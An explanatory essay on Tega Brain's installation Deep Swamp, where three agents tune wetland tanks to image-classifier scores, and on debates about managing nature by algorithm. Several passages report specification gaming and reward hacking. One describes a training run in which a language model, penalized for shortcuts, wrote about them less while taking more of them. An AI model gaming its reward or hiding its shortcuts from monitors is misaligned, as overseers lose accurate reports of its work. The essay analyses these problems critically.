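# Deep Swamp: Tega Brain's installation of three AI agents managing wetlands

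## What the installation is and how it runs

*Deep Swamp* (2018) is an installation by Tega Brain, an Australian-born artist and environmental engineer, in which three computer programs each run a glass tank of living wetland plants. The lit tanks have beds of gravel and sand, misters that make fog, and pumps that move the water. The installation also has a synthetic voice. In *Question of Intelligence*, an account of a visit to the work in New York in early 2020, Miranda Zúñiga describes the voice as female and says it spoke at intervals. Miranda Zúñiga also quotes the text in which the gallery asked what it would mean for autonomous computer systems to sustain wild places, if "wilderness" now means the absence of explicit human intervention.

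Each program is an agent in the computing sense, meaning that it repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. It observes the tank through photographs and acts by changing the growing conditions. Each agent has a name and its own objective. Harrison's is a wetland that looks natural, Hans's is a work of art, and Nicholas's is attention from gallery visitors. Brain's university and the New York gallery both give the names without explaining them.

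### Brain and the wetland as technology

Brain trained as a water engineer and worked in that industry for a few years. She told Hannah Thomasy, in *Synthetic Messenger*, that much of the work went into making "questionable developments more palatable", and that engineers don't get to ask why a project follows the logic it does. She also built wetlands for urban stormwater, which gave her the idea of experimenting with them in *Deep Swamp*, according to *Professor’s Work Explores Intersection of AI and the Environment*, a 2018 article from NYU Tandon, the engineering school where she teaches. A stormwater wetland is a shallow planted basin that holds runoff from roofs and streets long enough for sediment to settle and for plants and microbes to take up some of the pollution. "Wetlands are now seen as a technology," Brain says in the article, contrasting this with the long habit of building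 airports and parking lots on them.

Brain had already put a working wetland in a gallery with *Coin-Operated Wetland* (2011). A pump and pipes connect two washing machines to clear boxes of aquatic plants, dirt and water, with another box for the filtered water. NYU Tandon reports that people can do their laundry in a version inspired by the Chesapeake Bay. The wetland filters the water, and anyone can check the result by looking at it. The tanks in *Deep Swamp* have no comparable function, and their agents judge them by how they look in a photograph.

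Brain calls this kind of work "eccentric engineering". Her lecture slides, *Misbehaving Systems* (Brain, 2021), define it as an attempt to widen a system's metrics to take in more than human agendas, and add that the wider scope "often looks like misbehavior". A fuller statement published by Ars Electronica, the media-art organization in Linz, treats engineering as a cultural practice and favours "good enough prediction and minimal computing". *Deep Swamp* seems to approach the idea by showing the opposite, a system that serves human agendas, since naturalness, art and attention are all things that people look for in a wetland.

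### The tanks

The profile *Tega Brain*, on a website about artists who use AI, describes the work as a triptych of "semi-inundated environments". For the 2018–19 showing, it lists wetland plants, sand and gravel in glass tanks, served by pumps, acrylic pipes, lights, misters and electronics. It also lists custom software, three-channel sound and shade balls, the floating plastic balls that some water utilities spread over reservoirs to block sunlight and slow evaporation. *The Question of Intelligence*, Xiao's interview with the curator Christiane Paul, gives the same materials for the 2020 New York showing, except the shade balls and pumps.

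The shade balls may be missing from the shorter list because the work changed. A caption in the NYU Tandon article lists four tanks in the 2018 version, three with wetland species and one full of shade balls, but doesn't explain the fourth. It might have been a shared reservoir for the other three, since the installation had pumps and pipes and *Coin-Operated Wetland* also had a separate water box, but this is a guess. The 2020 version probably still had pumps, because the agents controlled the flow of water and something had to move it. Whoever wrote the shorter list probably counted the pumps under "electronics".

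On entering the New York gallery, Miranda Zúñiga heard artificial voices, some generating poetry and others reading out temperatures, soil humidity and other environmental measures. The poetry came from another artist's work. The readings may well have come from *Deep Swamp*, but they could also have come from AlphaGarden, a project in the same show built around a robot-tended garden in California. If they came from *Deep Swamp*, either the installation had sensors besides its cameras or its voice read out invented figures. Brain's description of how the agents work mentions only photographs.

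### The control loop

Brain gives the outline of the process in the NYU Tandon article, and The New School's *The Question of Intelligence* (2020), the press release for the New York show, adds what the agents can change. Together they give this cycle:

1. The agent takes a photograph of its tank every few minutes.
2. It computes a score, a number for how close the photograph comes to its objective.
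3. It reinforces the conditions that have scored highest so far.
4. It sets the light, water flow, fog and nutrients accordingly, and the cycle starts again.

The list of four controls comes from a single source, the press release. NYU Tandon's *Tega Brain Premieres Deep Swamp* (2020) repeats the list in the same words.

An agent's objective is different from its score. An objective such as "a natural wetland" is an idea that software cannot measure, so the programmer has to supply a proxy, or measurable stand-in. In *Deep Swamp* the proxy is some visual property of a photograph, and the score is how much of that property the software finds. Optimization is the search for the settings that give the highest score. In symbols, if *s* is the four settings, *x*(*s*) is the photograph of the tank under those settings, and *f* is the scoring program, the agent looks for the *s* that maximizes *f*(*x*(*s*)),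 an expression that does not include the objective itself.

In a hypothetical search, Harrison's current photograph might score 0.40. If the agent lengthens the bursts of fog and the next photograph scores 0.46, it keeps the longer bursts. If it then dims the lights and the score falls to 0.43, it turns them up again and tries changing the water flow. The procedure uses only the settings the agent has tried and the scores that followed, so it requires no knowledge of plants.

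Brain's word "reinforce" suggests reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from trial and reward, but it would fit a much simpler program equally well. A full reinforcement learner builds up a rule for what to do in each situation it might observe, such as adding more fog when the tank looks dry and bright. The simpler program records the best settings so far and tries small variations on them, as in the example above. It could produce everything Brain describes and would be easier to keep running for months in a gallery.

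Timing would cause problems for either kind of program. If "every few minutes" means every five, an agent takes 288 photographs a day and about 26,000 over a three-month show. With five levels for each of the four controls, there are 625 combinations, which an agent could try in a little over two days. That pace is reasonable for light and fog, which change the picture almost at once, but nutrients take days or weeks to work. By the time a dose has made a leaf greener or killed it, the agent has changed the settings hundreds of times, and a program that compares each photograph with the previous one will attribute the result to its latest change. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. The plants also keep growing when the settings stay the same, so conditions that scored well in the first week may score badly in the tenth. Standard methods can handle both problems, such as judging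 a setting by its average score over several days, but it is unknown whether Brain used any of them.

### The training pictures

The scoring program is, as far as anyone can tell, an image classifier, which rates how well a new picture fits each of a set of labels. Its makers give it many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, without anyone writing down what a wetland looks like. *The Environment Is Not a System* (Brain, 2018), an essay from the same year that does not mention the installation, similarly describes machine learning as deriving rules from patterns in data without a theory of what underlies them. A typical classifier returns one number per label for each new photograph, and the numbers add up to one.

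Brain made the work with TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning library, and a model already trained on ImageNet, a database of millions of pictures that people sorted under everyday nouns. She also used image searches for "wetland" and "audience" on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and for "landscape" on Google Arts & Culture, a site that carries reproductions from museum collections.

These facts suggest that the agents use a common shortcut, in which most of an ImageNet model is kept and only its last stage is retrained on new labels, though Brain has not described the procedure. The usual ImageNet models have 1,000 labels, including "lakeside" and "seashore" but not "wetland". Training a new classifier from scratch takes a very large number of pictures. An ImageNet model can already pick out edges, textures and shapes, so a few hundred pictures per label can be enough to retrain it,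 and a Flickr search supplies that many in an afternoon. The NYU Tandon article describes the agents as training on "massive collections of image data", which fits ImageNet better than the results of three searches.

No available description pairs the searches with the agents, but the match is easy to infer.

| Agent | Objective | Search that probably supplied its pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison | A natural-looking wetland | "wetland" on Flickr |
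| Hans | A work of art | "landscape" on Google Arts & Culture |
| Nicholas | Attention | "audience" on Flickr |

The evidence is best for Hans, because the NYU Tandon article describes that agent as mimicking landscape paintings. Harrison's row needs little argument. Nicholas's is odd because pictures tagged "audience" mostly show people, so a classifier that had learned from them would recognize a crowd, not an attractive swamp. That would make sense if Nicholas's camera filmed visitors through the glass, or if a second camera faced the room. The score would then rise when people gathered, and the agent would keep whatever settings had drawn them. Alternatively, the agent may score the tank alone and search for the fog and lighting that make some reeds look most like a crowd. Brain speaks of "attracting the attention of gallery goers", which makes a camera that films visitors more likely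 but not certain.

The scores also depend on how the labels are divided among classifiers. If one classifier covers all three labels, a tank's wetland score can rise only if its landscape painting or audience score falls. If each agent has its own classifier, each needs a second set of pictures to serve as "not a wetland" or "not a landscape", and the choice of that set would affect the score as much as the search did. Under both designs, the classifier must score a small glass box of plants under artificial light, which is unlike most of the pictures it was trained on. It can't classify the tank as "none of these" unless someone has given it such a label. Harrison's score could therefore be high because the tank resembles a wetland, or merely because it resembles the alternatives even less.

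### What remains undocumented

Paul, the curator, tells Xiao that the three agents have "different programmatic goals", but neither the interview nor the material from NYU Tandon and The New School gives much more detail about the software. None of these sources includes the name of the learning algorithm, the number of training pictures or a reference to published code. Brain has since discussed AI and the environment publicly, including in Art Intelligence Agency's podcast *Agent Tega Brain* (2021) and the talk *The environment is not a system* (2022). The published summaries of both cover only general questions about data and do not mention *Deep Swamp*.

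A bigger problem is that there is no log of settings and scores. With one, we could check whether Harrison's score rose over a show, whether the agent settled on one set of conditions or kept changing them, and whether the three tanks came to differ because of the software or because plants in separate tanks never grow alike. Without one, the claim that the agents optimize anything rests on Brain's description of what she built them to do, which is good evidence of the design but weak evidence of how well it worked.

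Even less is on record about the plants, which the materials lists identify only as "wetland plant species". The university and gallery accounts do not mention which plants survived a show, or whether staff trimmed them, replaced dead ones or overrode an agent that was overwatering its tank.

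## Three agents, three substitute goals

Without a log of scores, most of what anyone can say about the individual scores is inference, but the design does limit what the three agents could have responded to. If an agent works only from photographs, as Brain describes, only the colour, brightness, texture and shape recorded in them can affect its next choice.

### Harrison

Harrison's score probably measures resemblance to pictures that Flickr users tagged "wetland". Green leaves, upright stems and reflections on still water would all raise the score. This is a reasonable way to judge appearance, but NYU Tandon presents the work as a response to the idea that AI could help environments sustain themselves. To sustain itself, a wetland needs oxygen in the water, working roots and microbes that break down waste, and the camera records none of these directly.

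Fog is probably the easiest way to raise the score without improving the wetland. Thick fog would hide the pipes and the back edge of the tank, making the picture look more like a marsh at dawn, but the water would stay much the same. Extra nutrients could do more damage. They can turn leaves a deeper green, but they also feed algae, which shade the plants and use up oxygen as they rot. A green film on the water might even raise the score for a while. The agent could also work against natural dieback. Many wetland plants turn brown and die back for part of the year, which would lower the score if most of the tagged pictures show green marshes.

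### Hans

Hans's score probably measures resemblance to the landscapes on Google Arts & Culture, so the standard is what artists chose to paint in the past and what museums chose to keep and photograph. A dull imitation of an old marsh scene could outscore something nobody has painted before. *Deep Swamp* is itself a work of art, but a photograph of the whole installation, with its pumps and acrylic pipes, would probably score badly.

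The classifier can detect a painting's colours and some of its composition, but not who made it, what the artist was responding to, or whether it is any good. Hans might raise its score by dimming the lights to bring the tank closer to the dark tones of old oil paintings, or by adding fog to soften the background. Withholding nutrients could also raise the score while starving the plants, because leaves that lack nitrogen turn yellow and look like an autumn scene.

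### Nicholas

In the gallery text that Miranda Zúñiga quotes, Nicholas "simply wants attention". Attention happens in a visitor's mind, so a camera can only record outward signs of it. Nicholas's score probably measures how closely the camera's image resembles pictures of audiences. Whether visitors can affect the score depends on where the camera points, which no available description gives.

If the camera films visitors through the glass, fog and glare from the tank lights make people on the far side harder to make out. The agent could raise its score by clearing the fog and dimming the tank, which would give the camera a clearer view of the visitors already there but give them less to look at.

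A second camera facing the room would avoid that problem, but it would still detect only whether people were there, not whether they were paying attention to the work. In the 2020 show, the tanks stood just beyond David Rokeby's *The Giver of Names*, where Miranda Zúñiga arranged toys on a pedestal for a program that made poetry out of them. Anyone who stopped there might have counted towards Nicholas's score.

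Crowds also come and go for reasons unrelated to fog. NYU Tandon's *Tega Brain Premieres Project Deep Swamp* (2020) lists a two-hour opening reception. At one photograph every five minutes, Nicholas would have taken 24 pictures during it, and the crowd would have made whatever settings were running look very successful. When Miranda Zúñiga visited, the only other people in the gallery were two sitters, apparently busy with schoolwork. If they were in the frame, they would have added to the score even if they were ignoring the installation.

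If the camera records only the tank, visitors don't directly affect the score, and the agent could search for reeds that resemble a crowd just as well with the gallery closed.

### One rule, four settings

All three agents choose the settings *a* that maximize *s*(photo(*a*)), where *s* now stands for the agent's score. They differ only in *s*. The settings also affect the plants' health, but health affects an agent's choice only if it changes the photograph in a way that changes the score.

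The table shows an example of what can follow, using invented numbers and assuming that Nicholas's camera records only the tank. The last column is a botanist's rating of the plants after a month, from 0 to 1. No agent receives this rating.

| Light and fog | Harrison's score | Hans's score | Nicholas's score | Plant health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, thin fog | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Bright, thick fog | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
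| Dim, thin fog | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Dim, thick fog | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Harrison settles on bright light and thick fog, which look like a misty morning. Hans chooses dim light and thick fog. Nicholas chooses dim light and thin fog, perhaps because many pictures of audiences are taken in dark halls. The plants do best in bright light and thin fog, which no agent chooses.

Each agent has found its own highest score, so none of them has malfunctioned. The example doesn't prove that the agents must harm their plants. With other numbers, Harrison's highest-scoring setting could also be the healthiest, but the agent couldn't detect this and would drop that setting as soon as another one photographed better.

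### A bad score and a disputed objective

*Deep Swamp* combines two problems that need different remedies. One is that a score can fail to match its objective. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. AI researchers use the corresponding term "specification gaming" when a system satisfies the literal wording of its task without achieving what its designers intended. Harrison's fog would be an example of both. Nicholas's score would be a simpler mistake if the camera records only the tank, because the score would have had little to do with attention from the start.

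Better measurement can help with a flawed score. Someone could put an oxygen sensor in Harrison's tank or add the botanist's rating to Harrison's score. If resemblance and plant health counted equally in the invented example, bright light and thin fog would score highest at 0.74, compared with 0.655 for Harrison's original choice.

The other problem is disagreement over the objective, which would remain even if every score were perfect. The three agents aim for a natural wetland, a work of art and a crowd-puller, and accurate measures of these could still favour different settings. Adding plant health to the score doesn't settle the matter, because someone has to choose how much it counts. In the example, Hans switches to the healthiest setting only if health makes up more than 37.5% of the combined score. Neither photographs nor plant science can determine the right percentage, because it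 depends on how much plant health someone is willing to give up for a better picture.

Few engineers build a wetland for art or attention, but the ordinary purposes conflict too. Brain tells NYU Tandon that people build wetlands to purify water and to reduce flooding. A basin that stays full may suit the plants and microbes that clean the water, but it has less room for the next flood. Engineers could measure both effects accurately and still disagree about how high to keep the water.

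Brain seems more interested in this disagreement than in bad scores. In her essay, she argues that a systems view, which treats an environment as a bounded and knowable set of parts, implicitly raises the question "what should an ecosystem be optimized for?" She also separates the disagreement from bad scores when she writes that scientific forestry failed by its own measure, timber yield, but would have been considered a success if yields had held up while biodiversity declined.

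### The same pattern in recent AI systems

Image generators, programs that make pictures from written descriptions, offer the closest recent parallel to a bad score in *Deep Swamp*. Developers often train them against a second program that scores the pictures, much as Brain's agents adjust a tank against a classifier. The comparison is an interpretation, since the researchers who study the problem in image generators are not writing about the installation.

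In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one image generator against several scorers. They use "reward hacking" to mean that optimizing an imperfect proxy makes a system worse at its true objective. A scorer designed to predict human preferences led to vivid, oversaturated pictures. One that checked whether the requested objects were present led to simpler scenes built around those objects. Bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and similar defects appeared under every scorer they tried.

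They then tested eight existing scorers on 202 pairs of pictures, one flawless and one defective in each pair. The scorers rated the flawless picture higher between 39% and 68% of the time, counting ties as half, while chance would give 50%. Scores like these therefore did little to train generators to avoid the defects.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly direct counterpart to Hans's lamp, in which one scorer's ratings climbed steadily as the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. It traces the problem to how a common training method handles near-identical scores. The method compares several pictures made from the same description and divides the differences between their scores by the spread of the scores, so when the spread is tiny, trivial differences become strong signals. Photographs of one tank taken five minutes apart would also score almost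 the same, and an agent that kept every change that raised the score, however slightly, could easily end up responding to noise.

*Deep Swamp* has no published measure that the agents were not trying to raise, but image research has an equivalent of the plant-health column. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) optimized pictures for an aesthetic score and kept two other quality scores out of the process. Without any added constraint, the aesthetic score rose while the other two fell.

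Hong and colleagues did make the generator's pictures more realistic by improving the scoring. They built an additional scorer from about 200 example pictures, and it rated the flawless picture higher 80% of the time. When they added it to the human-preference scorer, the generator's realism rating rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but its aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Whether that is an overall improvement depends on how much each quality counts. The benchmark's default formula gives realism twice the weight of aesthetics, a choice like the percentage for Hans's plants.

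The parallel is limited because an image generator can change any part of a picture, even adding an extra limb, whereas Brain's agents have four controls and a tank of real plants. Their main ways to exploit a score are the lighting and the fog, so the gap between score and objective might be smaller, or at least less grotesque.

Language models provide an example that doesn't involve pictures. They often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can check it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased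 by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. If the shortcuts themselves also increased by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The training was presumably meant to produce a model that took fewer shortcuts, but it favoured one that wrote about them less. Harrison's fog would similarly hide the pipes in the photograph without removing them from the tank.

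AI systems vary a great deal in how often they behave like this. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. So developers can reduce the risk, and we can't tell how badly a particular system will exploit a proxy just from knowing that the proxy exists.

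### The objection that the work proves nothing

*Deep Swamp* would make a poor experiment, and it is not evidence for any of this. Each agent has a single tank, and no description mentions a planted tank without an agent for comparison. Brain chose the objectives, presumably for effect, and she has published no results.

The installation makes more sense as a demonstration of a structure. An agent that works only from photographs can't respond to what the photographs leave out, even if every plant thrives. Three agents with different objectives can also identify different settings as best without any of them making an error. Both points follow from the design, so they don't depend on data from the tanks.

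A gardener can learn something about a plant from its leaf colour, and a score based on photographs might track plant health well enough to run a tank for years. Someone could test this by planting twelve similar tanks, giving three to each agent and leaving three on fixed settings. After a season, a botanist who didn't know which tanks were which could rate the plants' health. The ratings would give some idea of how far each score departs from plant health, but they wouldn't show whether health was the right objective.

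## The case against managing nature by algorithm

### The wildness creator

The year before *Deep Swamp* opened, a landscape architect, a historian and an ecologist proposed a machine to look after wild places. *Designing Autonomy* (Cantrell, Martin and Ellis, 2017) asked whether a deep-learning system, which learns through many-layered neural networks, could keep natural processes going at chosen sites "without direct human interventions". Harvard's Graduate School of Design, where Cantrell then taught, describes the underlying paradox that reducing human influence on nature takes more and more human interference. The paper covers eight earlier projects that gave machines some of this work, including Seaswarm, a fleet of robots for cleaning up toxic spills.

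The three then imagined a "wildness creator", a learning program that would control sensors and machinery. They defined it as a system that sustains wildness "by enhancing nonhuman influences while countering all forms of human influence", according to Inhabiting the Anthropocene's 2017 review, which shares the paper's title, *Designing Autonomy*. According to *Automatic Wildness Creators*, a critical Zona-M blog post by the technology writer Marco Fioretti, it would cancel noise, block artificial light and remove litter and pollutants, using methods it had learned for itself and that people might not understand. It would also hide its own workings so that the place looked untouched by people to visitors.

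Harrison could cheat by hiding the pipes in fog, whereas the wildness creator's specification includes concealment. But a place that looks free of human influence may not be, and if a machine had to achieve both, the appearance might be easier. It could clear away the bottles and leave a colourless pollutant in the water.

The proposal is a thought experiment that its inventors don't recommend building. "That's not the direction I want to see us going," Cantrell tells Yong in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for *The Atlantic*, adding that the paper is partly tongue-in-cheek. The attraction, Ellis explains, is that a program that learned its own rules might find methods that had never occurred to anyone, whereas people who maintain natural places tend to "over-curate" them until everything fits what their culture considers important. His example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat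 the best human players of the board game Go with moves no person would have made.

The comparison with Go has a serious weakness: AlphaGo could surprise everyone because the rules of Go settle who has won, but no rule settles what counts as success in a marsh. Inhabiting the Anthropocene lists several goals that conservation biologists defend, including protecting rare species, keeping common ones abundant and preserving a particular mix. If one species starts to crowd out the others, these goals may conflict over whether the machine should cull it. The review credits Galaz and Mouazen with pointing out that choosing among such goals is a matter of values. Their reply to the paper, *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), calls for openness about the algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that conceals its workings. In *In the Garden of Anthropos*, Labrou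 and Montsenigos (2023) ask who would judge whether the machine's values were consistent with conservation, and who would stop it if they weren't.

*Deep Swamp* looks like an answer to this proposal. The 2020 gallery text that Miranda Zúñiga quotes includes a question about "autonomous computational systems" that "sustain wild places", wording close to the paper's. Whoever wrote the text may well have known the paper, but a direct influence is unconfirmed, and Brain's 2018 essay doesn't cite the paper.

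### AI for Earth

In late 2017 Lucas Joppa, Microsoft's chief environmental scientist, announced AI for Earth, which gave environmental researchers access to the company's cloud computing and AI tools. In the essay, Brain quotes his advice that people facing any environmental problem should ask how AI can help solve it. She objects that people who ask this have already decided what kind of solution to look for. In the interview *Sabotage, Implementation, and Expanded Geoengineering* (Brain, Kirsch and colleagues, 2025), she says she left engineering partly because so many climate proposals treated the environment as a system to be designed.

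The essay never mentions *Deep Swamp*, but other writers have connected the two. NYU Tandon begins its introduction to the installation with AI for Earth, and Shaw, in *Staying With the Soil*, quotes the essay's account of the systems view to explain the meaning of the tanks.

Joppa also argued that decisions would be easier and "less vulnerable to politicization" if people knew what was happening on Earth, and where. Brain replies that someone always decides what is worth measuring. She cites as a warning the software that scores defendants for American judges, which rated Black defendants as more likely to reoffend than white defendants with similar or worse records. The example shows that a data-driven score can be unfair, but it is weak evidence against mapping wetlands.

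It is better to judge such a map by what people can do with it. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Can AI help conserve Meghna’s vanishing wetlands* reports that wetlands in the Meghna River basin shrank from over 200,000 hectares in the early 2000s to 150,000 in 2024. Joppa is right that a figure like this can settle whether the wetlands are disappearing. But it can't determine which farmers or developers should give up land to restore them, and most of the politics is about that choice.

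It is unclear whether AI for Earth still operates under that name, but Microsoft has continued the same kind of work. Its article *How AI can help save hidden biological hotspots the planet needs* describes a wetland-mapping tool from a group called TealWaters, which is looking into Microsoft's Planetary Computer, a platform for global environmental data. Small cities without a wetland ecologist find the tool especially useful. This modest use of AI leaves the decisions with the city.

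### Timber, grass and ozone

Brain builds her argument on three historical cases, starting with German scientific forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Foresters measured trees, modelled their growth and replanted felled areas with the fastest-growing species. She reproduces a 1788 illustration that divides an imaginary patch of forest into 84 sections. Foresters left bushes and fungi out of their calculations because nobody could sell them as timber. They also left out the local people who had traditionally used the forest. After a couple of generations of felling and replanting, yields and forest health declined.

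This failure differs from Harrison's because the foresters could measure exactly what they wanted, which was timber. Their model left out things that timber depended on, and the evidence took nearly a century to appear because trees grow slowly. Better ecology and more patience could have corrected both mistakes, but they would not have restored the villagers' use of the forest, because that had never been part of the objective.

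The Grasslands Biome project, which began at Colorado State University in 1968, instead tried to measure everything. Hundreds of full-time researchers set out to account for all the energy entering and leaving a grassland. They followed animals while whispering into tape recorders, and put probes into the animals' digestive systems to see what they had eaten. Insects, birds and soil invertebrates were much harder to record. The researchers fed the results into a mathematical model that assumed the grassland would tend towards equilibrium, an idea that Brain traces to the botanist Arthur Tansley, an early user of the word "ecosystem" in 1935. The model revealed very few new ecological principles.

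Brain concludes that the project disproved its founding hypothesis, that mathematical models can capture complex ecological realities as inputs and outputs. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one family of models, because later modellers can drop the assumption of equilibrium. The case better supports a narrower claim, that a huge amount of data doesn't make up for a bad assumption in a model.

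Her third case is about Joe Farman, a geophysicist at the British Antarctic Survey who kept a single ground-based ozone sensor running in Antarctica through the 1960s and 1970s. When it showed a 40% drop in ozone in the early 1980s, he assumed it was damaged and replaced it, because NASA's satellites collected far more data and had reported nothing similar. The drop was real, and he published it after years of checking. Brain cites a response from NASA suggesting that its software had discarded the low readings as outliers.

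NASA scientists have disputed that version. They say the software flagged the low readings as suspect but kept them, and that staff were still checking them when Farman published. If so, the story is less about automation than Brain suggests, because the readings were available and staff had yet to accept them. Farman also began by treating the drop as an error. His advantage was a long record from one place and the persistence to keep checking it. An automated system could have the same advantage if its operators kept an independent instrument and looked at the readings the system rejected.

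Brain argues that machine learning would not necessarily avoid such mistakes, even though it needs no theory. Its main assumptions are that there is enough data and that the future will resemble the past. Rainfall records go back 250 years at most, and the climate was relatively stable for most of that time. Labrou and Montsenigos add that biodiversity data exist only for places with sensors.

Recent research supports this objection. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Enhancing nature's contributions to people*, a review of AI in ecosystem research that cites work from as late as 2025, finds that the research is biased towards richer countries, although some less-studied countries are exceptionally rich in species. Only about half of the models that predict what people gain from nature include estimates of their uncertainty. The objection applies more strongly to some uses than others. A forecast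 of a forest in 2080 depends heavily on the climate staying within the range of past records, while a program that adjusts a valve tonight depends on it much less.

### Assemblages and magpies

Brain prefers the term "assemblage" to "system". She takes it from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who studied the matsutake, a mushroom that nobody can cultivate. An assemblage is an open-ended gathering of living and nonliving things. Some eat each other, some help each other, and some happen to be in the same place. Tsing writes that assemblages "allow us to ask about communal effects without assuming them".

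Calling a grassland a system assumes that its parts work together as a whole, which leads easily to asking how to run it. The term "assemblage" leaves open whether any two parts affect each other at all, and it allows for the parts to change. A diagram of energy flows might show a walrus eating a mollusc as a transfer from one box to another, with the walrus otherwise unchanged. Tsing would call it an encounter, which can transform those involved in ways that nobody could have specified beforehand.

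The term is a useful warning that would have helped the Grasslands team. It is less useful to someone who has to set a water level, because that person needs some idea of what will happen next, and even a basic understanding of cause and effect is a small model. Brain does not reject prediction altogether, and the "good enough" kind she favours would allow a rough local model that its users expect to be wrong fairly often.

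She also welcomes one use of AI, the assisted identification of species in apps such as iNaturalist and Merlin Bird ID. A computer-vision program suggests what the organism in someone's photograph might be, and the answers gradually train it to make better suggestions. Brain gives the example of a person who learns that a local bird is a magpie and starts to notice the birds nearby. She thinks this use of AI produces more meaningful encounters with the environment and does not "automate them away".

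iNaturalist probably uses much the same technology as *Deep Swamp*, but its suggestions go to a person who can reject them, while Harrison's result goes straight to the pumps and lights. So Brain's complaint is mainly about what people connect a classifier to. The distinction is not absolute, because apps like iNaturalist also build biodiversity databases. A user's magpie sighting can end up in a model that a land manager uses, and the user has no say in what the manager does with it.

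### Machines as partners

The best reply to Brain is *Cultivated Wildness* (Zhang and Cantrell, 2023), an essay first published in a landscape journal in 2021. Zhang and Cantrell agree with much of her argument and reject efficiency as the sole aim of technology. They value biodiversity and also "technodiversity", a term they borrow from the philosopher Yuk Hui for a variety of ways of thinking about what machines are for. But they still want machines to help shape places as "co-producers" with plants, animals and people, and they hope the machines will do things nobody expected.

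Their strongest evidence is the Everglades, a heavily managed wetland of 1.5 million acres in Florida that many city dwellers regard as the ultimate wilderness. Sensors monitor the water, computer models simulate it, and a regional agency directs it through thousands of miles of canals and pipes with pumps, gates and spillways. Without automation, people with slower tools would still control the same canals, so anyone arguing against the algorithm has to show that those people would do better.

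Zhang and Cantrell also describe a University of Virginia experiment in controlling stormwater. Researchers simulated a drainage system modelled on one in Norfolk, Virginia, where two areas of land each drain into a retention pond with an adjustable valve at its outlet. A reinforcement-learning agent observes the water depths, any flooding, and the rain and tide forecasts for the next 24 hours, and sets the valves. It earns a reward for preventing floods and keeping the ponds near a target depth. The researchers trained and tested the agent on real rainfall and tide records.

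A simple reward of this kind would be

*r* = −(*F* + *c*·*D*),

where *F* is the volume of floodwater, *D* is how far the ponds are from their target depths, and *c* is how much the designer cares about depth compared with flooding. This is an illustration, and the researchers' own formula may differ.

The agent found a strategy that surprised Zhang and Cantrell. After rain filled a pond, it repeatedly opened and closed the valve to release a little water at a time. This caused minor floods downstream but kept their total volume below a threshold. They treat this as a discovery because engineers usually think about the volume of floods, while the agent made use of their frequency.

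It could equally be a case of specification gaming. The formula above penalises six floods of 10 cubic metres as much as one flood of 60, but someone whose street floods six times instead of once might consider the six floods worse. The designers could add a penalty for each separate flood, but they would then have to decide how many small floods are as bad as a large one. Which reading is right depends on what the people downstream would accept, which the simulation does not model.

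The experiment answers some of Brain's objections. The agent has measurements of the water it controls, which is a big improvement on judging a tank by how closely it resembles other people's photographs. Its score can also be extended, and Zhang and Cantrell report that the researchers were working on versions with competing goals, such as water quality. But Zhang and Cantrell acknowledge that most such programs stop learning once they are in use, so a changing climate will soon make them out of date. They add that training relies on restarting the simulation after each failure, and the environment has no "reset button".

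Zhang and Cantrell propose going further and giving up optimization in some projects. In *Algorithmic Cultivation*, a platform at the University of Virginia, robotic arms can prune and water plants without the goal of improving their growth. The designers want to see how the plants respond and how the machine then adapts. Zhang and Cantrell don't explain what would make the machine adapt in one way rather than another. If it learns from results, it needs some way to rank them, which is effectively a score.

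*Robots in the Garden* (Zhang, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a later project that makes the partnership idea more concrete. Two gardens at the City College of New York, one indoors and one on a roof, each have a robot that can seed, water and weed. The robots' standard software treats every plant that nobody planted as a weed. The team wants to replace this crude rule with image recognition that spares useful arrivals, such as edible purslane or the red clover that enriches soil. That would be an improvement, though someone would still have to decide which plants are welcome. In the first trials, in autumn 2022, the robots photographed the beds and watered herbs and lettuce as expected. Zhang and colleagues call the project evidence that collaboration between AI and other living and nonliving participants is "within reach", but successful watering is weak evidence for that claim.

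### Floodgates and peat

Most of the applications in the Stockholm Resilience Centre review monitor, predict or advise. Venice's automated flood barriers, which are not in that review, act directly to keep high water out of the city. *From dingoes to AI* (Roudavski and Brock, 2025) cites research showing that the barriers protect Venice but disrupt the build-up of sediment that the coastal wetlands need. High water carries mud onto the marshes, so closing the barriers to protect the city also keeps that mud from the marshes.

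Better data would not solve this, because the barriers harm the marshes when they work as intended. A wider score might help, since the operators could count the sediment that each closure keeps from the marshes and leave the gates open for some of the smaller floods. But they would then be asking shopkeepers to put up with wet floors for the sake of a marsh, and they could not determine from sensor data how often that is reasonable.

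Farmers on peat soils face a similar choice. The University of Cambridge's *Smarter water management for peat soils* describes PeatWaterWise, a tool that helps people monitor and manage the depth of the water table. Drained peat reacts with oxygen and releases carbon dioxide, while keeping water close to the surface limits these emissions but can make the land harder to farm. The tool can inform this choice, but the best water level depends on how someone values the harvest against the emissions. Because the tool supports a decision instead of making one, a neighbour or a regulator can at least question the person who decides.

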